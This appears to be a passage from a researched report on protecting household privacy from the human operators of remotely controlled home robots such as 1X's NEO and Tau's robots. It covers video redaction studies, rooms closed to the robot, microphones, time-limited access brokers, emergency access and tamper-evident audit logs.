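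In one scene, the researchers tried to hide a television, a desktop computer and two laptops completely. Blur and abstraction hid them no better than unaltered video. Blackout and inpainting did significantly better, but viewers still identified a fair number of the items from the cables and speakers around them. One viewer reported two laptops on chairs "blocked by black squares".

Hiding a whole area was easier. When the researchers blacked out a doorway, no viewer could describe anything in the hallway beyond it. In the third scene, they hid the titles of two well-known romance novels on a shelf of four books. Blackout and inpainting hid both titles from everyone, while viewers of the blurred clip identified 6.25% of them. Inpainting also made viewers miss books that were there. Hubers and colleagues therefore recommended inpainting for "can't tell", blackout for "can't observe" and blur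 for "can't discern".

The researchers then asked 30 people to drive a similar robot around an unfamiliar flat with a games controller. The drivers had to imagine that they worked for a cleaning agency and list the cleaning supplies in the kitchen and living room. For half of the drivers, the researchers hid the signs that children visited. They took away the toys and a pushchair, hung a black bed sheet across the bedroom doorway and put blurred copies of family photographs in the frames.

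Drivers with the signs hidden found an average of 5.33 of the six supplies, compared with 5.13 for drivers who could see them, so hiding the signs did not measurably hurt the search. It also made drivers less likely to think that children regularly visited the flat. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with that statement was 2.13 with the signs hidden and 3.86 with them in view.

The bed sheet acted as a filter with no delay and no missed frames, so the experiment is evidence of what redaction could achieve if the software never made a mistake. The drivers also only had to spot objects such as a bottle of floor cleaner, which takes less visual detail than picking them up. But most drivers who saw the ordinary flat worked out, without seeing a child, that children visited it, and blurring the family would not have hidden signs of children such as the pushchair.

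### What people want to hide

In their first survey, Butler and colleagues asked 50 people what worried them about a remotely operated robot at home. Privacy was raised by 44% before any question mentioned it, and 36% mentioned harm to people or property. Respondents worried more about the bedroom and bathroom than about the living room and kitchen, and more about an operator seeing a bank statement than seeing jewellery.

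Many of the most sensitive objects, such as bank statements and credit cards, have private information printed on them, so the researchers concentrated on filters that remove text. In a second survey, 47 people looked at nine objects, including a credit card, keys, pills and an unmade bed, with and without four filters. For every object, they were more comfortable with the colour-shifted superpixels than with a blur or an edge drawing. One respondent said the superpixels let the robot know that an object was a credit card "but nothing else".

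The survey also suggests that a list of tick boxes is a poor way to ask customers what to hide. People who saw a picture of a credit card, a pair of trousers or a messy room were significantly more worried than people in the first survey, who had only read the words. Butler and colleagues recommended showing customers images of their own homes when they choose their privacy settings. A robot company could do this during setup by letting the owner look through the robot's camera with each filter on.

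No single setting would satisfy everyone. Butler and colleagues asked people whether they would show operators clearer images so that the operators could work better. 59% said yes on conditions such as keeping certain objects or rooms hidden, 19% agreed unconditionally, and 16% refused. The respondents were mostly young people recruited by email at a university. An older customer who cannot bend to pick things up might agree to show clearer images in exchange for better help.

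### Eighteen drivers who tried to pry

Butler and colleagues then asked 18 people to operate a PR2, the robot that Willow Garage's remote workers had driven. The robot stood behind a barrier in the same room, and the operators wore headphones playing background noise, so they had to rely on the screen. They moved the robot's arms by dragging controls on a 3D model.

Each driver worked with three views. The clean view combined the ordinary camera picture with coloured 3D points from a depth sensor. The obscured view applied colour-shifted superpixels, blacked out anything closer to the sensor than a set distance, and kept only the 3D points that belonged to objects on the table, without their colour. The box view showed only plain boxes where the objects were.

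With each view, the drivers had four minutes to put three objects into a box. They then took a quiz about what they had seen, such as whether the objects included medication or political literature, and wrote down any text they could remember. Then they used the robot again, this time to find out as much as possible, and retook the quiz. They pushed objects around to see the labels, held them up to the camera and tested whether they were soft enough to be fabric.

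The drivers put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clean view (p = 0.72), and rated the obscured view only 0.67 points harder to use on a five-point scale. They rated it 2.06 points better for privacy when they were trying to pry.

With the clean view, drivers scored twice as high on the quiz after prying as after only doing the job. With the obscured and box views, prying did not raise scores significantly. Drivers who pried through the obscured view also scored significantly lower than those who pried through the clean one (p < 0.001).

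The results from prying matter most for insider misuse. A dishonest operator can still use the robot's hands to turn over an envelope, but can't read the address if the filter covers the whole picture.

With 18 drivers and at most three objects to move, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance, so the high p-value for the job itself does not prove that the two views were equally good. Prying under the filters might also have brought small gains that a larger study would detect.

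### Whether the results apply to housework in 2026

The drivers also got much better with practice, especially with the box view. Butler and colleagues varied the order of the views between drivers, so practice did not simply favour one view, but their improvement still made the results harder to interpret. The improvement is encouraging for a company, because an employee who has used a filtered picture for months should lose less time to it than a volunteer new to the robot.

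But moving three objects into a box is much easier than most housework. Superpixels could merge a white sheet with a white mattress, so the operator would have to guess where the sheet ends. They also remove small details such as crumbs and stains, which a cleaner has to see. An operator pouring water would need to see how full the glass is. Butler and colleagues did not measure whether filters led drivers to knock things over.

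Operators now get a sense of depth from their headsets, and a filter might spoil that if it drew its patches separately for each eye. Engineers could avoid this by calculating the patches once and using them for both images, but someone would need to test how well operators can work that way.

Strong filters will probably work for carrying laundry or putting away toys, but not for scrubbing a bath. Butler and colleagues suggested that filters could change with the task. An operator wiping a counter might see the area around the robot's hand clearly and the rest of the kitchen in superpixels. A letter beside the cloth would still be readable, so the household would need to put it away first.

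### What 1X promises to blur

1X has promised a narrower form of redaction that hides only people, but press accounts differ on how much of a person it hides. New Atlas reported that NEO's camera feed will blur people in view. The Jerusalem Post reported that owners can have figures blurred so the operator cannot see them. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that 1X would blur only the faces of anyone who did not want to appear.

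Whether the robot blurs the whole person or only the face matters most to someone who is undressed, because blurring only the face leaves the body in view. Blurring only people who object would require the robot to know who had objected, probably by recognising them. Blurring the whole person is the likelier design because more of the accounts describe it, but it is unclear whether NEO does this by default. Jang and colleagues do not mention blurring in the launch announcement.

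Even a perfect blur over every person would leave most of the home visible. SMARTmania pointed out that the operator could still see everything from the dishes in the sink to the letters on the table. Pill bottles and computer screens would also be visible. Blurring people therefore helps against voyeurism but does little to prevent information theft. Financial information was among the top concerns of the people Butler and colleagues surveyed.

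In 2015 Butler and colleagues avoided filters that had to recognise particular objects, because companies would use human operators where software could not recognise things. AI can now recognise a letter or a pill bottle in most ordinary pictures, so 1X could offer to hide these as well. It would have to make exceptions for tasks that involve these objects, since an operator needs to see a pill bottle to put it away.

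Blurring does not make people anonymous to someone who knows the address. If the booking is in one woman's name and the operator sees one blurred figure, they can guess who it is. Height, clothes and the way a person walks help the operator tell residents apart. A stalker could still learn when the woman is at home and where she sleeps.

A stranger who has leaked footage but no address could try using software to identify the blurred people in it. A blur spreads the information in a face across neighbouring pixels without removing all of it. If the stranger had clear photographs of possible matches, they could blur those in the same way and train a model to compare them with the footage, without needing to restore the face. A silhouette filled with one flat colour is safer because it leaves no detail inside the outline to compare.

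### Thirty-six seconds an hour

Software that blurs people has to detect them in every frame. If someone is in view for an hour of video at 30 frames a second and the software misses them in 1% of the 108,000 frames, the operator receives 1,080 unblurred frames, or 36 seconds of video. A higher frame rate doesn't change that total time if the miss rate stays at 1%. At the 90 frames a second that 1X lists for NEO's cameras, the operator would receive 3,240 unblurred frames an hour, which also last 36 seconds.

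In practice, the misses cluster, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and software that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If the misses were independent, they would appear as brief flashes about three seconds apart. The software is most likely to fail when a person is in an unusual position or partly hidden, such as bending over a bath or standing half behind a shower curtain. All of the hour's 36 missed seconds could come while one person is getting out of the bath.

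The software would hide people more reliably if it were trained on more examples, but no company should be collecting pictures of people getting out of the bath. A low average error rate, measured on clothed adults in well-lit rooms, would therefore be weak evidence that the software hides people when they most need it.

If the software briefly loses track of a person, it can keep the blur in place for another half-second. It can also delay the video slightly, so that when it finds the person again it can blur the frames it missed. A ten-frame delay would put the picture a third of a second behind, making the robot harder to steer. Neither method works if the software never detects the person.

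A safer design hides everything by default and reveals only what the task needs, such as the tabletop within the robot's reach. A mistake would then usually hide a plate from the operator instead of exposing a person, although somebody leaning over the table could still appear. Butler and colleagues tested an obscured view that worked partly this way, since its 3D points showed only the objects on the table. An operator steering the robot through a room needs to see more. But 1X says NEO can navigate the home by itself, so it could walk to the laundry basket with the operator's screen blank and turn the picture on when it arrives.

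### Why the robot has to do the blurring

A company could blur the video at the operator's station, on its own server or on the robot. If the station blurs it, the clear video still reaches the operator's computer, and a technically skilled operator might turn the blurring off. If the server blurs it, the operator receives only the blurred version, but an engineer or administrator with access to the server could open the original.

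If the robot hides people and private rooms itself, the unaltered video never leaves the home. The robot can still use the full picture to walk and avoid obstacles while sending an altered copy to the operator. Hubers and colleagues defined their three aims on this basis, as limits on the remote user, not the robot. To see more, an employee would have to change the robot's software, which is harder than opening a file. A computer as powerful as NEO's can easily find people in live video, so the processing required is a poor reason to do it elsewhere.

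The need for training data is a stronger reason to keep footage unblurred. Tau, for example, trains its models on unblurred footage. A company could blur the operator's live feed and still save a clear copy for its engineers. This would protect the household from the operator but leave it exposed to everyone who handles the recordings. Customers should ask whether the company blurs the saved video as well as the live feed.

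A camera can go further and obscure the image until nobody can make sense of it. The University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) describes such a design. The researchers tried to reconstruct recognisable images from the camera's output and failed, then invited others to try. A human operator would be unable to use the camera because its images are unrecognisable. But a robot might use such a camera for simple work on its own, and uncover its ordinary cameras only for a session that the owner had approved.

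### Rooms the robot will not enter

Closing a room to the robot avoids the problem of missed frames, provided the robot stays out. According to KTVU, Tau relies on its operators to obey the customer's list of closed rooms. A dishonest operator might therefore still steer the robot into a bedroom on that list.

A robot can enforce the boundary itself. It estimates where it is by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored map, on which the owner marks the closed rooms. Before the robot carries out a command, its software calculates where the movement would take each part of the robot's body, and refuses if any part would cross the boundary. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, so if the software checked ten times a second, the robot could move 14 centimetres between checks. The boundary needs a margin at least that wide, plus an allowance for errors in the map. Only the owner should be able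 to move the boundary, because otherwise a support agent could open the room from the office.

An operator can still see into a private room that the robot is kept out of. A NEO vacuuming the hallway has fisheye lenses that could show an operator most of a bedroom through an open door. Residents may not expect this. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an interview study in which people assumed that a humanoid robot's camera worked like human eyes and could not see objects behind its back.

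Software could black out the view through the door of a private room, much as the bed sheet did in the experiment by Hubers and colleagues. The robot would estimate the distance to each part of the picture, work out which parts are inside the room and cover them. Mirrors would cause mistakes, because a hallway mirror can show the bathroom but make it appear to be somewhere else. Shutting the door is more reliable, as long as the robot will not open it. NEO can open doors for guests, so its software would also need to stop it from opening the doors of private rooms.

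Limiting how freely a robot can move would address a privacy concern. Windl and colleagues asked 90 people to rate their privacy concern about 12 imaginary home assistants that differed in their ability to move and to handle things. Concern rose with both abilities, but movement had the larger effect (a partial eta squared of 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for handling things). Participants read short descriptions rather than encountering real robots, so the ratings reflect what they expected to feel.

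Accounts also differ on what NEO's no-go zones do. SMARTmania reported that the robot does not enter them at all, so an owner who makes the bathroom a no-go zone has to clean it themselves. Ynet reported that the ban applied when a person was controlling the robot, so NEO could still clean there autonomously. SMARTmania's account is more recent and agrees with New Atlas, so a complete ban is somewhat more likely.

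Separate settings for the operator and the robot would be better, because an owner could then let NEO vacuum the bedroom by itself without ever letting an Expert in. This would help only with chores the robot can do alone. Making a bed or scrubbing a bath may still need an operator, and the household would then have to choose between letting one into the room and doing the work itself.

Tau has the safer default. Its robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer asks otherwise, while NEO's owner has to mark the rooms to close. An owner who skips that step during setup would leave the whole home open. 1X could combine the two approaches by adopting Tau's default and enforcing it with software.

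### What the operator can hear

Blurring video and keeping the robot out of certain rooms do not block sound. A robot in the hallway can pick up an argument in a bedroom it may not enter, and a voice can identify someone whose face is hidden. People also say things aloud that they would not leave in view, such as a card number given to a bank over the phone.

Tau avoids this problem by disabling its robots' microphones, as The Gadgeteer and KTVU reported. The protection is stronger if Tau has physically disconnected the microphones, because an employee might be able to turn them back on if they are only disabled in software. Tau's operators can still do a good deal of cleaning without sound, although they would not hear a smoke alarm or a tap left running.

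NEO has four beamforming microphones, according to its product page. A voice reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software can use the differences to amplify sound from one direction and suppress the rest. This helps NEO recognize a request in a noisy kitchen, but it could also help someone listen to one conversation across the room.

*1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an entry in Robots in Life's unsigned robot directory, lists "audio masking" of personal conversations among NEO's privacy controls, but this is weak evidence that the feature exists. In the launch announcement, Jang and colleagues write that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and listens only when appropriate. This describes the voice assistant and does not establish what an Expert hears during a session.

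Masking speech is also difficult. Software on the robot would have to detect and mute a voice immediately, and the first word might still get through. Sending the operator no sound at all is simpler. The robot could still listen for a smoke alarm, breaking glass or the word "stop", and put a written warning on the operator's screen. It could also halt by itself when somebody says "stop", which Tau's robots cannot do with their microphones off. Unless 1X confirms that NEO keeps speech from the operator, owners should assume that an Expert can follow any conversation near the robot.

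## Limiting which staff can reach which robot, and for how long

Filters and closed rooms limit what an operator can see once connected to a robot. A company can also limit which employees can connect, to which robot, and for how long. Critics doubt that such limits hold, because the company's own staff write the software that enforces them and could change it. Cloud-computing companies have the same problem, since their engineers run the machines that hold other firms' files. Google and Microsoft have published their methods for restricting those engineers, and much of what they do would work for household robots.

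### Access only for the task in hand

Under least privilege, employees start with no access and receive only what their current task needs. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe how Google applies this rule. They suggest that engineers imagine wanting to harm their own company, then ask what they could do and whether anyone would notice. At a badly run robot company, any operator might be able to open any robot's camera at night without anyone noticing.

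Barrett and colleagues give the example of a young company that lets every support agent open every customer's records. The company can first restrict access to agents with an open ticket (a numbered request for help). Later it can let those agents open only the records of the customer the ticket concerns, for a limited time and with that customer's approval. Until September 2017, Ring had neither restriction.

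Requiring a ticket number protects customers only if software checks it, because otherwise an agent could type in any number. The software should confirm that the agent is assigned to the ticket and that the robot belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.

Job titles are too broad a basis for permissions, because giving every operator the same rights lets each one connect to every robot. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, warns that role-based access can increase privacy risk when a role gives someone access to more information than they need. It also describes access rules that depend on the time, the place and the item requested. Under such rules, an operator's access could change from hour to hour with the bookings.

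Viewing a robot's camera, moving the robot and exporting its footage should each require a separate permission. Ajax Systems, which makes security systems, has separate permissions for watching a camera live, opening its archive, downloading from the archive, listening and turning the camera. A monitoring company's employees get none of these permissions unless the owner has granted them to the company.

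An operator folding laundry through a robot needs to see and move but doesn't need to save pictures. A support agent could test a stuck wheel without seeing the room if the company provided a command that turns the wheel and reports the result. Barrett and colleagues recommend small, single-purpose commands like this. Permission to listen could also be separate, since BGR reported that NEO's operator can hear through the robot, and few chores require sound.

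Permission to move a robot's arms is harder to narrow, because the movements used to dust a shelf can also open a box on it. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem with servers, where the actions of engineers who can type any command are hard to restrict or audit. Least privilege can therefore limit which home an operator sees and when, but it does much less to limit what the operator does there.

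Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Barrett and colleagues say a company should always be able to tell who can reach any given piece of data. With thousands of robots and a roster that changes daily, this requires good software and someone to fix its mistakes, which could lock an operator out while the robot is holding a pan.

### Access that ends by itself

Just-in-time access prevents permissions from outlasting the task. An employee requests access for a stated purpose and receives it for a fixed period. Microsoft says the engineers who run Microsoft 365, its office software service, have no standing access to customers' data. They request it through a program called Lockbox, which checks that they are eligible, hold the right role and have a business reason. The request must also fall within their area of work, stay under a maximum time and have a manager's approval. Lockbox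 withdraws the access when the time runs out.

NIST recommends removing temporary accounts automatically because administrators are less consistent when they remove them at their own convenience. If the users that ADT technicians added to customers' accounts had expired after each visit, technician Telesforo Aviles could not have kept watching customers for years.

Session limits restrict how long a connection can last and how many an employee can have at once. Microsoft's remote-desktop system disconnects an engineer after 15 minutes of inactivity and signs everyone out after 24 hours. Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend a new sign-in at least once a day, partly to limit what someone with a stolen password can do. Access to a camera in a home should end when the booking ends, because a day is too long.

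The number of simultaneous sessions will matter more as robots improve. The Gadgeteer suggested watching for the point when Tau's operators supervise more visits than they drive. An operator who supervises four robots needs four connections, but the system should refuse a fifth. NIST notes that such a limit does not cover one person using several accounts.

A company also has to be able to end a session early. According to NIST, someone whose permission has been removed may keep access to a file until they next try to open it. A robot operator in the middle of a session already has the video open, so the system has to cut the connection as soon as a supervisor suspends them, instead of waiting for the next sign-in.

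These limits inconvenience customers when a job overruns. If an operator's access expires at 11:00, the robot may leave half the dishes in the sink, and the operator cannot work while waiting for new permission.

### A second person's consent

Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before the system carries out a sensitive action. Barrett and colleagues say this prevents mistakes and discourages dishonest employees, who must recruit or deceive a colleague.

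Two-person approval fails if the second person cannot refuse. An engineer may be reluctant to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent reviewer check a share of the approvals. The independent check is probably the better choice at a small robot company, where the operator and the supervisor may know each other well.

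A company should require two-person approval only for unusual requests, such as exporting a recording or extending a session. If a supervisor had to approve every session, spending two minutes on each would take about 33 hours a week at Tau's target of 1,000 weekly cleanings, and the supervisor would soon be approving requests without reading them.

The customer can be one of the two people. Microsoft offers this through Customer Lockbox for Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. An engineer who cannot solve a problem with ordinary tools requests temporary access, which a Microsoft manager may have to approve. If the engineer needs the customer's data, Microsoft emails the customer, who can read the support ticket before approving or denying the request. The request expires if nobody answers within four days. For Microsoft 365, the limit is 12 hours, according to Microsoft's *Manage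 Customer Lockbox requests*.

Google says it denies its staff access to cloud customers' data by default. An employee must give a valid reason and get another person's approval, and customers can also require their own approval.

These documents show that very large companies can run such a system and still support their customers. They describe how the controls should work but not how often staff evade them, so they are weaker evidence of how much misuse the controls prevent. The customers are also businesses, which can negotiate terms and employ someone to read the requests. Azure customers need a support plan to use Customer Lockbox, but households should get the equivalent without paying extra.

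### One hour in a kitchen

Suppose a NEO owner books help cleaning the kitchen from 10:00 to 11:00 on Tuesday. The booking software creates a ticket with the time, the chore, the permitted room and a random number for the robot. It keeps the owner's name and address in a separate system that operators cannot open.

Every connection must go through a broker, a program that controls who may reach which robot. Just before 10:00, the broker picks an operator at random from those on shift, free and trained to clean kitchens. It checks that the operator has signed in at a company workstation, then issues a credential, which is a digital pass that works only under the conditions written into it.

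| Condition | Example | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Person and place | Operator 31 at workstation 6 | Connecting from home, or lending the pass to a colleague |
| Robot | Robot 4471 | Looking into another home |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:00 | Looking in again that evening |
| Task | Clean the kitchen | Driving into the bedroom, if the robot enforces the boundary |
| Rights | See and move | Saving or exporting pictures |

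If the robot also requires a token signed by the owner's phone, the broker cannot open the camera without the owner's approval.

The credential expires at 11:00. The robot then stops sending video, puts down whatever it is holding and ignores further commands. If the oven is still dirty, the owner can ask for 15 more minutes in the app. Only the owner can make this request, as with the original booking, and a supervisor confirms that the job is unfinished before the broker issues a new credential.

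Operators must not be able to choose a home indirectly. An operator who could decline any number of jobs could keep refusing until a particular robot came up. The broker should therefore reveal nothing about a home before the session starts, and a supervisor should ask the operator about repeated refusals.

Withholding addresses stops operators from looking customers up, but an operator may still recognise a customer. An envelope on the worktop may show the customer's name, and the street may be visible through the window. Recognition is especially likely at Tau, whose operators work in the same city as its customers. According to KTVU, one of its robots makes weekly visits in San Francisco's Mission and Noe Valley neighbourhoods. The broker could privately compare operators' addresses with customers' and never assign an operator to a home near their own.

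Someone at the company still has to be able to find a resident's address if the resident collapses. The operator could press a button to alert an emergency desk, whose staff could look up the address and call an ambulance without showing the operator the address.

### How much the broker reduces access

If a company has 10,000 robots in homes, an employee with standing access to all of them has access to 240,000 robot-hours a day. An operator who can connect only during assigned sessions in an eight-hour shift has access to at most eight.

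This comparison exaggerates how much more one person could watch with standing access, since even a dishonest employee can follow only a few cameras at once. Under the broker, the employee can no longer choose which home to watch or when, as the Ring employee did to find bedrooms.

Tau would gain less from limiting access because its robots are in customers' homes only during visits. If Tau meets its target of 1,000 one-hour visits a week, an employee with access to every visit could reach 1,000 hours of live video a week. A full-time operator limited to assigned visits could reach about 40 hours.

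### Random assignment and stalking

A stalker needs to see the same home repeatedly, so randomly assigning operators makes stalking harder. Suppose a household books one session a week and the broker chooses among 50 operators with equal probability. Each operator would see that home about once a year, whereas a regular operator would see it 52 times. If the household always books on Tuesday and only ten operators work that day, each would see the home about five times a year.

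But random assignment exposes each household to more operators. About 33 of the 50 would connect at least once during the year. If each operator independently had a 1% chance of being an abuser, as in the earlier illustration, the household would have about a 28% chance of encountering at least one, compared with 1% if it had a single regular operator. The expected number of sessions with an abuser is the same either way, about half a session a year. Random assignment spreads those sessions across more households, so fewer households face a whole year with the same abuser.

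Rotating operators is a good trade-off for someone who fears a stalker. A person who mainly fears being seen undressed gains little from it and may prefer a familiar operator, who also learns where the saucepans go. A broker could offer that customer a group of five operators, each connecting about ten times a year. The broker should also let any customer block an operator by staff number without giving a reason.

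### Operator rooms without phones

An operator whose credential blocks exporting can still photograph the display, so operator rooms need a phone ban like Sama's. Microsoft makes other forms of copying harder by giving its engineers laptops with disabled USB ports, no email and limited web browsing. A robot company could give its operators similar computers and have them leave their phones in lockers.

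Tau restricts its live feed to an operator station in its own building, and BGR reports that NEO's operators work at 1X's headquarters in California. Both companies could therefore supervise their operators in person. Neither press account mentions a ban on phones, though such a rule would be easy to publish.

Staff who share a room can notice a colleague's odd behaviour, as someone did at Ring, but only the person wearing a headset can see its picture. The company could copy the view to a wall screen, which would make spying harder to hide but show the customer's kitchen to everyone in the room. A screen that only the shift supervisor can see would be a better compromise.

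Supervised rooms also cost more than letting staff work from home. The company has to rent the space and pay people to work there at night, and it loses applicants who live far away. As companies grow, these drawbacks may tempt them to abandon the rooms.

### Emergency access

In some emergencies, staff cannot wait for a booking. A robot might stop against a door with a child on the other side, or its owner might be unconscious and unable to approve access. NIST allows for an override when human life is threatened, provided the system records its use. Engineers call this "breakglass" access, after fire alarms kept behind glass.

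Cloud companies keep such exceptions too. Microsoft does not ask for the customer's approval when it has to act urgently to restore a service, prevent data loss or investigate a security incident. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of the company's products, notes that Microsoft can also bypass Lockbox for legal reasons. Google's engineers can reach data without the customer's approval during an outage. Google says it logs this access and lets customers of supported services see the logs.

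A dishonest employee could invent an emergency and use breakglass access, which is meant for emergencies, to bypass the broker. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies limit this access to a small team, monitor every use closely and test the mechanism regularly. For a zero-trust network, in which being on the office network brings no special access, they also recommend allowing breakglass access only from specific rooms with extra physical security.

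At Google, the employee's own team usually reviews each use of emergency access afterwards. Teammates understand the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a system they have no reason to use. If staff often need emergency access for the same task, the company probably lacks a safer tool for it. At a robot company, for example, supervisors might regularly open the camera just to free a jammed gripper.

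A supervisor can handle many robot emergencies without video by ordering the robot to stop, lower its arms or back away from a door, and relying on its sensors to avoid people. The supervisor should get camera access only if that fails, and for a few minutes at most. The robot should announce the connection aloud while the system alerts every adult in the household, and someone outside the supervisor's team should review the recording the next day.

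If a robot refuses all video until the owner's phone signs a token, the company cannot look in during an emergency when the owner is unable to respond. Any exception that the company can trigger by itself weakens that protection for everyone, so each household should decide in advance whether to allow emergency video and who can approve it. An older woman who lives alone may want the company to look in if she stops answering, or may prefer that her son approve the connection from his phone. A family with someone usually at home could switch emergency video off.

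Emergency access matters more for NEO than for Tau's robots, which never work without an adult at home.

### Collusion and administrators

Neither the owner's approval nor the broker can stop misuse during an approved session, so the company still needs filters and reviews of the recordings. The broker is also vulnerable to employees who collude and to the administrators who control it.

If 1% of employees would abuse their access and the broker picked two at random, the chance that both were dishonest would be one in 10,000. In practice, dishonest employees find each other, and colleagues may stay silent, as they did for six months in Verkada's chat channel. To make collusion harder, NIST suggests rotating the people who give approvals, and the broker could choose an approver from another team.

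An operator could also collude with someone outside the approval process, such as a member of Tau's delivery crew. The operator might see an expensive watch and the crew member would know the address, so together they would know what to steal and where. Tau could make this harder by not telling the crew which operator will drive the robot, though in a company with only a few operators the crew could probably guess.

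Administrators are harder to limit because they can change the broker's rules. An administrator might add a rule that lets their own account reach any robot, use that access for an evening, and then delete the rule. NIST recommends that the people who manage access not also manage the audit records, so that an administrator who did this could not erase the evidence.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that checks software and settings before they run on Google's servers, so that an employee acting alone cannot reach user data without authorisation and a reason. A robot company could protect its broker in a similar way by requiring a second engineer to review every change to it.

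Separating these duties requires more staff than some companies have. A start-up with three software engineers may have one who writes the broker, runs it and reads its logs. It could pay an outside firm to hold the logs and approve changes, but that would slow urgent repairs. For a small company, having the robot check the owner's approval is probably better protection, because it does not require a large staff.

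With these additions, a company can enforce its access limits on most employees most of the time. Operators and support agents, who make up most of the people with access, cannot rewrite the broker. The few employees who can would have to recruit an accomplice or deceive a reviewer.

### What robot companies publish

Tau's published rules are much stricter for live video, which only the operator sees, than for recordings, which staff can open from outside the building. Supervisors and support staff can see footage only if there is a complaint or an operating or safety problem. KTVU's account includes no such condition for the engineering team or the contractors that store and process the data.

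This imbalance will grow as Tau stores more footage. At 1,000 one-hour visits a week, Tau would have 52,000 hours after a year, less whatever customers had asked it to delete. An engineer with access to all of it would have far more homes to choose from than any operator. Tau could apply its rule for live access to recordings as well, by giving engineers only the clips for the chore they are working on, without booking details, and ending that access when the project ends.

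Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists when the company may use the cabin camera during a ride in its driverless taxis: when a rider asks for support, when it needs to detect whether seats are occupied, or when an operator has to help in an emergency. A green symbol on the rear touchscreen shows that the camera is active. But the exceptions are broad. Tesla collects cabin-camera data by default from riders in its invitation-only early programme, uses the camera to check that a safety driver is paying attention, and uses it after each ride to look for dirt and lost property.

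A household robot cannot leave its cameras off as a taxi can, but its maker could publish a similar list of when a person may view the images. Tesla's notice is clearer about when the camera is in use, and Tau's rules are clearer about which employees can look. Customers need both kinds of information, along with some evidence that software enforces the rules.

Owners of 1X's NEO robot can set time windows in which the company's operators may take control, according to Ynet. 1X did not specify in its launch announcement or its website privacy policy from that time whether supervisors, support agents or engineers can open the robot's camera.

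Robot makers that sell to businesses are not necessarily more specific. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, for a robot that moves boxes in warehouses, limits access to customer support staff and certain people working on improvements. It names the groups, as Tau does, but a warehouse is less private than a bedroom.

Buyers could ask 1X how many employees can open their robot's camera when the buyer has no session booked. A company with a working access broker should be able to give the number, and it should be zero except in an emergency.

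## Recording sessions and detecting misuse

An operator who connects to the right robot at the right time can still read a customer's bank statement while wiping the counter. Børnich says that 1X monitors its operators, which should expose such misuse. Critics doubt that anyone could distinguish it from ordinary work, or prove it if the operator denied it. Detecting misuse depends heavily on what the company records, and even more on whether anyone reviews those records.

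### What to record

If a customer complained that an operator went through a bedroom drawer, an investigator would need an audit log that records the robot's movements as well as the operator's connection.

| Entry in the log | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Operator's staff number and workstation | Who connected, and from where |
| Robot and ticket numbers | Whether the operator had a reason to use this robot |
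| Start and end times | Whether the session matched the booking |
| Camera direction | What the operator could see |
| Commands | What the robot touched or opened |
| Zone crossings | Whether the robot left the room where it had work |
| Snapshots and exports | Whether anyone copied pictures |
| Approvers | Who agreed to an extension or to emergency access |

The log should also show where each command came from. Otherwise, on a robot that a person and an AI model control together, like Tau's, an operator could blame the software for opening the drawer. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each instruction to a robot with its source, such as an operator, a camera or an AI model, and keeping the label in the audit record.

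A staff number identifies the operator only if it belongs to the person at the controls. An Indianapolis police officer faces charges for allegedly using a colleague's login to Flock's licence-plate readers to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. A robot company could make it harder to use a colleague's login by requiring a fingerprint or a physical security key when an operator puts on the headset.

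Asking staff to type a reason for their access adds little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found police searches of Flock's camera network with reasons such as "LMAO" and "idk", and more than 6,300 marked "TBD", according to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*. Flock has since replaced the text box with a list of offences, but an officer can pick a false reason as easily as type one. A robot company can avoid the problem by copying the reason from the customer's booking.

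### Making changes to the log detectable

An administrator who misuses a robot, or wants to protect a friend, might edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect the change. The software gives each entry a hash, a number computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so the entries form a chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recomputes such a chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

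In a simplified example, the code for connecting to the robot is 12, the code for opening a drawer is 45 and the code for disconnecting is 20. Each fingerprint is 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus the new entry's code, reduced to its remainder after division by 97. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its fingerprint is just 12. The second is 29, the remainder when 31 × 12 + 45 = 417 is divided by 97. The third is 46, the remainder when 31 × 29 + 20 = 919 is divided by 97.

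The administrator now changes the second entry from opening a drawer to opening the dishwasher, code 44.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connected | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Opened a drawer (changed to the dishwasher) | 29 | 28 |
| 3. Disconnected | 46 | 15 |

If the administrator leaves the stored fingerprint at 29, it doesn't match the second entry. If the administrator changes it to 28, the third entry's fingerprint should be 15 but is still 46.

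This toy version is easy to cheat, because a code of 142 leaves the same remainder as 45. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

But the administrator could also change the 46 to 15. All three entries would then match, and nobody who had only the company's copy could detect the edit. Someone outside the company's control therefore has to hold the original 46. The owner's phone is a convenient place to keep it, and the robot could send the phone its latest fingerprint and a count of the entries every few minutes. The count is necessary because deleting the last entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out about the log of a biosecurity screening system.

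A company's own check of its log is weak evidence in a dispute with a customer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this objection to Amazon's cloud-logging service, whose integrity checks require customers to trust Amazon.

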